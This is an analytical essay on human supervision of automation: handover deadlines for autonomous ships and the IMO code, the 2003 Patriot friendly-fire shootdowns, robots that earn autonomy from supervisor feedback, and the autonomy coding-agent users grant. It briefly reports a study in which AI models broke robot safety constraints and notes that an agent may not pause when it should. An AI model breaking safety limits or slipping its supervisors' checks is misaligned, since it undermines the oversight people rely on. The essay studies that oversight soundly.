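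Rødseth and Wennersberg argue that it would be very hard to prove that a fully autonomous ship could cope with everything, though they concede that such a ship would in one sense be simpler because it would not need to hand over control. Shared control leaves less to prove about the software but adds the need to show that the handover works.

### Can software predict its own deadline?

Software can predict some deadlines well, such as when a battery will run out or when the ship will reach a narrow channel, and it can call the operator early. Other vessels are much harder to predict. A ship half a mile away on a parallel course is no threat unless it turns, but a sharp turn at 10 knots could cause a collision in about three minutes.

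If the automation is designed to allow for any nearby ship turning towards its own, its deadlines in busy water will be so short that it calls the operator almost constantly. Relying on other ships to follow the collision regulations reduces the number of calls, but the automation will then sometimes be wrong about what they will do. The designer has to choose how much unexpected behaviour to allow for, because the timing condition does not specify it.

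Machine learning adds another difficulty. Murray, Rødseth and colleagues point out in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* that AI performs well only in situations it has been trained on or programmed to handle, which makes its true performance hard to quantify. Fjørtoft and Rødseth accept that designers may not know in advance whether an AI system will find a safe solution. For such cases, they suggest either setting a fixed time after which the system must alert the operator or having the operator supervise from the start.

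Both options require the system to recognise what kind of situation it is in. If its sensors miss a small wooden boat, it may calculate a deadline of 18 minutes when the real deadline is two. A level 3 car has the same weakness.

Independent sensors would reduce this risk. Fjørtoft and Rødseth describe a project that tested whether sensors on land could provide some of the information a ship needs about its surroundings. These could detect a boat that the ship's own sensors had missed, but only along routes where they are installed. Software can therefore probably predict useful deadlines on a familiar, well-monitored route, but there is much less reason to trust its predictions in crowded or unfamiliar waters.

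### Can a company measure response time in advance?

The response times in the SINTEF papers are rough estimates. Fjørtoft and Rødseth based theirs on experience from conventional shipping and allowed up to 10 minutes for an operator who might be asleep. The later papers use 20 minutes. Even that may be too short, because grogginess after waking can last longer, according to the research for EASA on airline pilots.

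Rødseth and Wennersberg consider it very likely that an operator in a control centre could take over in less than a minute. They rely partly on experiments in which car drivers needed about seven seconds. The comparison is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because a ship's operator uses different displays and has to understand a different kind of situation. A driver is also already in the vehicle and can look straight at the road.

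A company could measure its own operators' response times in a simulator or with unannounced drills during ordinary shifts. Averages would not be enough, because the condition depends on the slowest response. No number of drills can establish an absolute maximum, but about 300 successful responses in a row, each within 90 seconds, would support a success rate of 99 percent. Frequent drills would also help keep operators in practice.

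Response time also depends on how busy the control centre is. MUNIN, a European research project that began in 2012, proposed one operator for every six ships, with colleagues in a back office to take over complex incidents. Suppose an operator needs one minute to understand a call and three more to resolve it. If a second ship calls just after the first, the operator may not be ready to act on the second call for five minutes. A practised operator who could easily meet the 90-second deadline for one ship would miss it for the second by several minutes.

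The maximum response time should therefore include the longest acceptable wait in the queue as well as the operator's reaction time. A storm or a satellite failure could make many ships call at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

### Two trials on short Norwegian routes

The best-known autonomous ship project is the *Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre electric container ship that carries fertiliser from a factory at Porsgrunn to the nearby port of Brevik. Its owner, the fertiliser company Yara, ordered the technology from Kongsberg in 2017. The ship began commercial service in 2022 with a crew on board, and the plan was to test the automation on the route before removing them.

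The Norwegian grocery company ASKO has two electric vessels that carry lorry trailers across the Oslo fjord between Moss and Horten. They also entered service with crews, but ASKO designed them to eventually sail with no one on board, supervised from a control centre.

Rødseth and Wennersberg noted in 2023 that most known projects, including these, had to stay within a defined area of fairly sheltered national waters. These routes suit the timing condition because the ships repeatedly meet the same channels, ferries and port operations. A crew on board can step in if the automation or the control centre responds too late, and the company can record how much warning the automation gives and how long operators take to respond.

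A good record on one short route is weak evidence that a ship will perform well on another. If the *Yara Birkeland* operated in the English Channel, for example, its software would have to handle far more ships, and its operators would have to learn new traffic patterns.

### The international code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and expects it to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

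In the meantime, IMO wants to collect evidence from ships that use the code. It scheduled work in December 2026 on a framework for doing so. Shipping Australia compares the exercise to a stress test, since nobody yet knows how well the code works in practice.

The full text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), adopts the idea of an operational envelope. A ship's envelope should set out:

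- its functions, the states it can be in and how its owner will use it
- its geographical area, including communications coverage and traffic
- environmental limits
- operating limits for each mode during a voyage
- how people and automated systems divide the work
- anything else that significantly affects its operation

The code suggests environmental limits such as wind, sea state, visibility, water depth and daylight. It also gives an example of a traffic limit, which is no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles. The applicant must propose a value for X and justify it to the authority of the country where the ship is registered. This flexibility is sensible because a small ferry and a large tanker need different amounts of room, but two authorities could accept quite different limits for similar ships.

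The requirement to state a geographical area differs from the SINTEF proposal, which was meant to make approval independent of specific places. Under the code, changing a ship's planned operation requires repeating the affected part of the risk assessment. This makes it harder to move a ship to a new area, but gives the authority a chance to notice local dangers that a general description missed.

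The code distinguishes between the limits of one system and those of the whole ship. Each automated or remotely operated system has its own operational design domain (ODD) and should be able to detect whether it is operating within that ODD. If one system leaves its ODD but the ship can still operate safely within the ship's envelope, the ship is in a "degraded state". If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state, and if that is not enough, the crew or control centre should activate a contingency plan.

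The code is less precise about timing than the SINTEF researchers are. Under the code, operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control, but it gives no number of seconds or formula. It does call for an alert when a critical system is about to leave its ODD, not only after it has left. An authority could make "ample time" much easier to check by requiring each applicant to state the response deadline and maximum response time, with evidence for both.

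The code also makes it hard to justify letting the officer sleep, as in the earlier example, because the people responsible for managing the ship should always be "able and prepared" to take over from its autonomous functions. An owner who wanted the whole crew to sleep would probably need a qualified operator on watch ashore.

### Remote masters and crews

Every ship under the code must have a human master, or captain. The master may work from a control centre if nobody is on board, but must be on the ship if anyone is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one can be in charge at a time. Before taking command, each needs enough time to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship and the control centre.

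Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those required by the international convention on seafarers' training, known as STCW. They also need:

- training in remote operation and in the systems they will use
- a demonstration that they can perform their assigned duties
- familiarisation with each ship they are responsible for
- emergency drills, including joint drills with any crew on board

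Crew members on the ship need their usual qualifications and extra training in its automated systems.

These requirements are stricter than Waymo's for its remote agents, which is reasonable because a ship's remote operator may have to take full control.

An authority may count remote work as equivalent to sea service when an operator renews a certificate, so an operator could stay qualified for years without going to sea. Recent work in a control centre is arguably better preparation for the job than old experience on a bridge, but someone who mostly watches ships sail themselves gets little practice in handling them. Under the code, companies should design watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive, but it sets no minimum amount of manual practice.

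Authorities can consider operator skill and how busy the waters are when they approve a ship's envelope and staffing, but the code does not give more skilled operators wider limits or require higher qualifications for a busy strait than for open water. Each ship needs a document stating the minimum staff for its operation, and a control centre that runs several ships also needs an approved plan for covering all their watches. There is no fixed maximum number of ships per operator, but if a company adds a second ship to a centre approved for one, the authority may have to reconsider the assumptions behind its approval.

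## The Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003

Soldiers running the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq had about a minute to respond, and sometimes much less, whereas an operator supervising an autonomous ship may have several minutes. Twice within two weeks, the soldiers fired on friendly aircraft that the system had classified as enemy missiles, killing two British airmen and an American.

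### What the automatic mode decides

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van, where an officer and an assistant watch the tracks on their displays. The computer uses each object's flight path and other characteristics to classify it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the signal of a radar such as Patriot's own.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, but in automatic mode they have few other ways to influence an engagement.

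The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more traffic and objects are easier to confuse, so when the Army fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army began using the mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an interception. It kept using the mode afterward because Patriot appeared to succeed against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, with no effect.

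### The Tornado

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet. The aircraft was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

The Tornado's descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew's display showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. Even with the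 codes loaded, the battery might have received no reply if the power failure was complete.

The crew knew little about the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation found no negligence.

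Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the crew had less than 10 seconds. He mentions the figure in passing in a sentence about ballistic missiles, and may be referring to a different interval. The board's figure is probably better, because the board examined this incident in detail and had witness statements from both countries.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of what happened. One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified its command centre, which also designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each unit's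 report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley's account differs on the order to fire. After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. When the false track appeared, the tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but in automatic mode the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. Hawley says the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

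Hawley also says that there was no missile to hit. Electromagnetic interference had created a false track, and when the interceptor switched on its seeker to look for a ballistic missile, it detected the F/A-18. Postol's explanation, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, is that two similar radars tracking the same aircraft can produce such a "ghost" between them. If so, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because its radar may have helped cause the error.

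The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence against the track looked clear only in hindsight. Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Nobody was hurt.

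### Thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile

A Defense Science Board (2005) task force reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its public summary lists nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight successful and one probably successful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The task force judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation, which would be needed in a heavy missile attack, was poorly suited to these conditions.

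The table uses invented error rates to show why the ratio matters. It assumes that Patriot detects all nine real missiles and has one chance to misclassify each friendly flight.

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Share of all missile alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

With only nine enemy missiles fired, an error rate of one in 10,000 flights would have made nearly a third of the alarms false. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same error rate would have made fewer than 1 percent false, and crews could reasonably have trusted almost every alarm. The real error rate may have been even lower, since two aircraft were shot down in 41,000 sorties, but those two still made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements.

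A sky with few enemies can be a hard environment for a system that has to tell friend from enemy, because almost every object it might shoot at is friendly. Patriot's operating limits should have been tighter for that reason. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, similarly argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that if Patriot could not tell a missile from an aircraft, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

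### Known faults in identification

The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. The RAF board thought the Army should have narrowed them to the known threat from Iraq. It also found that whoever planned the Tornado's route home had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

The encrypted IFF system had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board task force was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defence systems also did not reliably share what they detected, and the task force wrote that a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".

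Testers had also seen Patriot mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. The study attributes this to the way the Pentagon buys software, in which contractors worked from fixed requirements and soldiers tried the result only when it was too late to change the basic design.

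### Crews trained to trust the system

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory in 2004 how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge had described the same problem in control rooms. Hawley found that Patriot crews also lacked the knowledge to respond well in that minute.

Hawley quotes the Army's classified inquiry, which criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgement. Crews practised procedures until they could perform them smoothly, and their units certified them on that basis. They learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. After the 1991 war, the Army had cut training and put less experienced soldiers in key positions,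 even as upgrades made the system more complex.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained by the standards of the time. The RAF board found that their training had covered generic threats but not the specific threat from Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm. Certification based on such training is a poor proxy for skill, because a crew that can operate the system may still be unable to tell when it is wrong.

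Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. In the model of harm as h(1 − p), even a fully staffed crew has a p of zero if it always accepts the computer's classification.

### Would better crews have prevented the deaths?

*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators probably could not have reduced the risk much, because Patriot's identification problems left them very little time and information. Hawley puts more weight on expertise, but he too doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this job.

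The case for more skilled crews is strongest for the Tornado. The crew only had to doubt the display long enough that the computer might correct its error, without identifying the aircraft themselves. They had some reason to doubt that it was an anti-radiation missile, since aircraft normally launch those and the coalition controlled the skies. An expert crew might have worked this out in a minute, particularly if they had practised with false alarms.

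But waiting would have risked the crew's own lives. A real missile would not have sent an IFF reply either, and they had no wider picture of the airspace to check the display against. An excellent crew could have made the same decision. A crew that doubted the system too much and vetoed a genuine engagement could cause a loss like the one in the 1991 war, when a software fault stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

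In the F/A-18 case, the Patriot crews and commanders had less time, and tracks from two batteries appeared to match. No one could reasonably have been expected to recognise a ghost track in a few seconds. But if Hawley's account is right, the director could still have prevented the death if he had known that "ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode. Better training might have taught him that, and a control that kept preparation separate from permission to fire would have protected a less expert director as well.

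Better crews would therefore probably have had a fair chance of saving the Tornado and some chance of saving the F/A-18, but nobody has tested this by putting expert and ordinary crews through the same two situations. The other remedies were more dependable. According to the RAF board, a working IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado's loss whoever was on duty.

Here, as in the ship research, skill can help only if the crew has time to use it. If the Army wants crews to judge the machine, it has to give them more time, or more information before the alarm sounds.

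### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each engagement needed specific permission, which would often take too long to get against a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one. The Air Force still held that authority when he wrote in 2017.

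The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. It gives commanders the control they had wanted from the standby setting, without the hidden risk that the tactical director missed. Crews can still use the automatic mode in a mass attack, when approving every shot could overwhelm them.

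The Defense Science Board task force had asked for more operator control of this kind, a repaired IFF system, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The RAF's commander recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off and that Tornado cockpits warn of every type of IFF failure.

The Army also updated Patriot's software and tested a coordination centre at battalion level, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement. Hawley reported that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent" in the 2006 test of these changes. The test unit had completed its training events but had not reached the required performance. The result is a reason not to rely on new software alone, but it does not show how well a properly prepared unit would have done.

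Training changed less than the equipment did. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but courses did not become much longer. Hawley's team successfully demonstrated a programme of repeated practice on difficult cases with expert feedback. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they gained the several years of experience that Hawley considered necessary. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester later concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

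Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, later developed cheaper desktop exercises in which crews work through ambiguous situations without a full simulator. Soldiers reported statistically significant improvement in six of 11 areas of understanding and skill, but these self-ratings do not establish that the soldiers would stop more wrongful engagements.

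### The USS Gettysburg in 2024

On 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two F/A-18s that were returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed one aircraft and another narrowly missed the second, but nobody died, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, some of them systemic. Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles earlier than the crew expected, which put more strain on people and equipment. As in 2003, the victims were friendly aircraft on their way home. But this crew had just faced a real attack, so a rule to distrust alarms would have been dangerous.

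### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*), in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, so Patriot's automatic mode fits the definition.

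The 2023 version includes these requirements:

- **Human judgement:** commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- **Testing:** the weapon must work as expected in realistic operational environments, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Significant changes to the system call for further testing.
- **Training:** operators and commanders must understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and the services must review training and procedures periodically.
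- **Controls:** trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The requirement for clear controls directly addresses the confusion over "ready". The requirement for "appropriate" judgement is much looser. It does not call for a person to approve every shot, and it sets no minimum decision time or standard of expertise. Hawley complained that an older requirement for "positive human control" was so vague that developers could meet it with "a warm body" at the console. They could meet the judgement requirement the same way unless each programme states what its operators must be able to notice, and how quickly.

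Senior officials must normally review a new autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use. The directive exempts from these reviews supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. A system like Patriot may qualify, although the testing and training requirements still apply. The exemption makes sense for a mass attack, but it would be safer if it lapsed when many friendly aircraft were in the area.

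Realistic testing is also difficult. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system misidentifies fewer than one friendly flight in 20,000, testers would need to run about 60,000 friendly flights without misidentifying any, more than the coalition flew in the 30 days. Most of those flights would have to be simulated, with ordinary crews operating the system and with faults such as a silent IFF transponder or a missing data link.

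## Autonomy that widens with experience: learning robots and coding agents

Regulators and designers usually set a system's operating limits before it starts work. A robot could instead start under close supervision and gain autonomy in one kind of situation at a time, as its supervisors find less to correct. This is a form of graded autonomy, in which a system's permission to act alone expands or shrinks in steps. Adaptive automation responds to the operator's current workload, whereas this approach relies on a record of people's past responses to the machine. Programmers who use AI agents already do something similar when they stop approving every step.

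### Competence-aware systems

The most detailed version comes from a group that includes Connor Basich and Shlomo Zilberstein of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, define a robot's competence at an action as the level of autonomy that costs least overall, including the cost of human help. Their main example is a car that has to pass a parked lorry by driving into the oncoming lane. It can use four levels:

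| Level | What the person does | Feedback the car receives |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Drives | None |
| Verified | Answers a request before each manoeuvre | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised | Watches, ready to take over | An override, or nothing |
| Unsupervised | Need not be involved | Usually nothing |

The car chooses a level for each action, so it might wait behind the lorry unsupervised but ask before edging out.

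An "autonomy profile" lists the levels of autonomy the car may use for each action in each situation. Some limits are permanent, such as a legal ban on automated driving near a school, while others are cautious starting points that can change. A "feedback profile" predicts how the person will react. Every response, including silence, becomes a labelled example of what the car faced, what it did and whether the person objected. In the experiments, a standard machine-learning method turned these examples into probabilities, which let the car apply what it learned at one junction to similar ones.

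The car then plans the whole trip to minimise a combined penalty for the driving, the overhead of each level (such as waiting for a remote operator), and the person's time and effort. It may take a longer route to avoid places where it would need a lot of help.

### One left turn, worked by hand

In the group's navigation experiment, a simulated car has to turn left at a junction with a pedestrian. The turn itself costs the same at every level of autonomy, so the totals differ only by the cost of the person's involvement. Driving costs the person 10 units, answering a request costs 2 and supervising costs 1. A refusal adds 3 and an override adds 10. For simplicity, this example assumes that the car hands over control after a refusal, which adds another 10.

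| Level | If the person objects to 10% of such turns | If the person objects to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 10 | 10 |
| Verified | 2 + 0.1 × 13 = 3.3 | 2 + 0.95 × 13 = 14.4 |
| Supervised | 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5 |
| Unsupervised | 0 | 0 |

The car does better under supervision than by handing over control, unless the person objects to more than nine turns in ten. With these penalties, asking first is always worse than being supervised.

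Unsupervised driving has zero cost in either case, because nobody is there to object and turns in this simulation never end in a crash. Based on cost alone, the car would always drive unsupervised. Only the autonomy profile prevents this, so the rule for changing that profile matters more for safety than the cost calculation does.

### Asking for a higher level

The car occasionally considers a level next to one it may already use, favouring more efficient ones. If its profile does not yet include that level, it must ask the person for permission. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. They prove that a system that starts within the limits its supervisor would accept will never go beyond them. They also prove that it will eventually find the best level for every action if it meets each situation often enough, can reach the best level one permitted step at a time, and learns from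 a person whose standards stay the same.

In the experiments, software simulated the human operator. It allowed unsupervised driving once the predicted chance of an override fell below 15 percent for navigation, or 5 percent for passing an obstacle. Suppose the operator overrode 2 of the car's 20 supervised left turns. The estimated chance of an override is 10 percent, so the car could turn left unsupervised under the navigation rule. But with only 20 turns, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent. A real operator would need a much lower threshold and many more turns.

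### What the experiments found

In an earlier paper, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, simulated a robot that delivers parcels on a campus. The robot could see the colour of each door, but it had to learn from people's responses which colours it could open in which building. It also had to learn which pedestrian crossings had poor visibility. On a single repeated delivery, its use of the four levels changed as follows:

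| Delivery | No autonomy | Verified | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| 25th | 25% | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 100th | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| 150th | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

After 150 deliveries and about 275 responses from the simulated person, the robot had settled on the best level of autonomy in almost all the situations it met. When each delivery was different, it needed about 450 deliveries and 375 responses to do the same across the whole campus. A simulated car passing an obstacle settled on the best level in almost 90 percent of situations with fewer than 60 responses.

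The 2022 navigation experiment used a map of the area around Amherst. Over 100 trips, the car in effect narrowed its operating area to suit its competence. It changed its routes to avoid the town centre and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads would have required frequent help. On one fixed route, the car became clearly cheaper to run than one under constant supervision after fewer than 40 responses.

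These are good results for efficient learning but weak evidence of safety, because the researchers wrote both the world and the simulated supervisor, and defined the best level as the one that supervisor would accept.

### When the supervisor is inconsistent or wrong

Basich and colleagues tested people who gave the intended response 80, 90 or 100 percent of the time and otherwise responded at random. They also tested one who began at 60 percent and improved by 10 points per trip. The car found the best level in all four cases, but the 80 percent supervisor had to respond roughly twice as often. This may be partly because, when this supervisor means to object, random responses reduce the override rate to 90 percent. At that rate, supervision and handing over cost the same, so the car has little reason to prefer either.

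Consistent feedback can also look random if the robot doesn't record what the feedback depends on. If a robot can push doors but not pull them, and doesn't record which kind it faces, a person who correctly approves only the push doors will seem erratic. The researchers' method searches the robot's unused data for a feature that explains the responses. In one driving simulation, the person took over whenever the car kept traffic waiting behind it. Without a feature for waiting traffic, the car learned to hand over control in many situations it could have managed. Once the feature was added, the car needed fewer than 50 responses to reach the best level of autonomy, or close to it, in every situation it visited.

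Real people are harder to predict. The group analysed overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype car and found that different features mattered to each. Most of the correlations were weak. The paper's text gives a maximum of 0.4, but two figures in the table are higher, the larger being 0.55. Also, when a driver brakes because of impatient traffic behind, the signal the car receives reflects social pressure rather than danger.

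Consistent mistakes by the supervisor do not average out the way random ones do. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the system is only as competent as its supervisor believes it to be. An overcautious supervisor restricts a capable robot unnecessarily, which wastes effort, but a complacent one is more dangerous. Suppose the car handles one left turn in five badly. A supervisor who catches 95 percent of the bad turns overrides 19 percent of all turns, so under the 15 percent rule the car may not turn unsupervised. A supervisor who catches only 60 percent overrides 12 percent, and the car gets permission.

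If harm is modeled as h(1 − p), the override rate is roughly h × p, so it falls when the machine improves but also when its supervisor stops paying attention. Basich and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that people understand the robot well enough to stop any action it cannot perform. They suggest a training period and standard criteria for giving feedback, which would help. An employer could also have a second person review recordings of turns that nobody overrode.

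These systems also gain permission more easily than they lose it. Gated exploration adds autonomy levels to the profile but never removes them. In the navigation experiment, once a car was driving unsupervised, it received no more overrides, so it had no feedback showing that conditions had changed.

### ARC: permission that can lapse

A proposal from September 2026 puts more emphasis on narrowing autonomy. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance), argue that people who deploy robots confuse what a machine can do with what it is allowed to do. For instance, if a care-home resident asks a robot for insulin, the robot should refuse and call a nurse, even if it could fetch the drug.

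ARC has three stages. The first tests the robot's AI model on physical safety, and the second has an independent body assess the complete robot. In the third, the site's operator and a named responsible person authorise one robot to do one type of task at that site. The same robot could therefore have wide permission in a warehouse and narrow permission in a care home.

Each authorisation has an autonomy level from A0, remote control, to A5, fully open autonomy, which no robot can currently qualify for. Other parts of the authorisation cap that level:

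| Condition | Highest autonomy level |
|---|---|
| Physically assisting a person | A2, with live supervision |
| Clinical actions on the body | A1, with the robot at most a tool of the health worker |
| Software fixed, or updated only in tested releases | A4 |
| Learning on site | A3 |
| Learning from a whole fleet | A2, unless each site controls its updates |

The strictest cap applies, so excellent navigation cannot compensate for a risky task. Experience in an institution does not count towards permission in a private home, where the surroundings are less controlled.

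A robot starts with provisional permission. To earn A3 for a task that brings it close to people in a care home without touching them, it needs at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours and no unresolved near-miss, minor injury or more serious incident. When something goes wrong, it must also secure what it is holding, announce the problem, withdraw, notify the responsible person and wait, in that order, at least 98 percent of the time.

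If the robot later fails to meet its conditions, its permission is automatically suspended and drops by one level. Minor injuries and near-misses also trigger suspension. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, ends the permission.

Automatic demotion is the best idea in the proposal, because a manager who depends on the robot has reasons to postpone demoting it. But a drop from A3 to A2 means the care home suddenly needs more supervision, perhaps from staff who have lost practice, so a demotion rule also needs a staffing plan.

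The 400-hour test is also weak. Its limit works out at one intervention over the whole test, so if interventions occur at random, a robot that needs them twice as often would still pass about 41 percent of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a robot meets the limit would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention. As with the learning car, an inattentive supervisor makes the record look better, and no dimension of an ARC authorisation measures the supervisor's skill.

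Eide and Holt say their thresholds are proposals that have not been tested empirically, and they hope to calibrate them with data from a Nordic research programme on care robots. Their main evidence is a Google DeepMind study in which every leading AI model tested, including GPT-5, broke at least 30 percent of the safety constraints for a particular robot body. That result supports testing the whole robot and limiting its permissions, but not any specific number of hours. For the caps on physical contact, they cite a 2022 paper about older people's perceptions of social robots, which is weak evidence for a safety limit. Their case study of a meal-delivery robot uses illustrative scores, and they report no trial of the full scheme.

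### How users of coding agents change

A coding agent is an AI program that follows ordinary written instructions to read and edit files, run commands and test its work. Its user can approve each action in advance, or let it run and interrupt when something looks wrong. These options closely resemble verified and supervised autonomy, except that users can switch between them at any time.

The largest study of how people choose is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic develops the Claude models and analysed millions of interactions with them, including the use of its coding agent, Claude Code. It compared users by how many sessions they had completed:

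| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The median turn, measured from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

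Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand and so have less reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when needed. The agent also limits itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This resembles a ship calling its control centre early, though Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

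However, people were less involved in complex tasks. In a separate sample of 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Approving each action becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. The Claude model that classified the actions tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figures may be lower.

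### Skill, trust or different people?

Growing trust is the simplest explanation for the rise in automatic approval. The rise was gradual, as one would expect if users relaxed after repeated successes. But Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have wanted more automation from the start and only later changed the setting.

Experienced users may also differ from new users for reasons other than experience. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been confident programmers from the start, and more cautious people may have used the tool less or given up. To separate learning from selection, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time and report how each changed.

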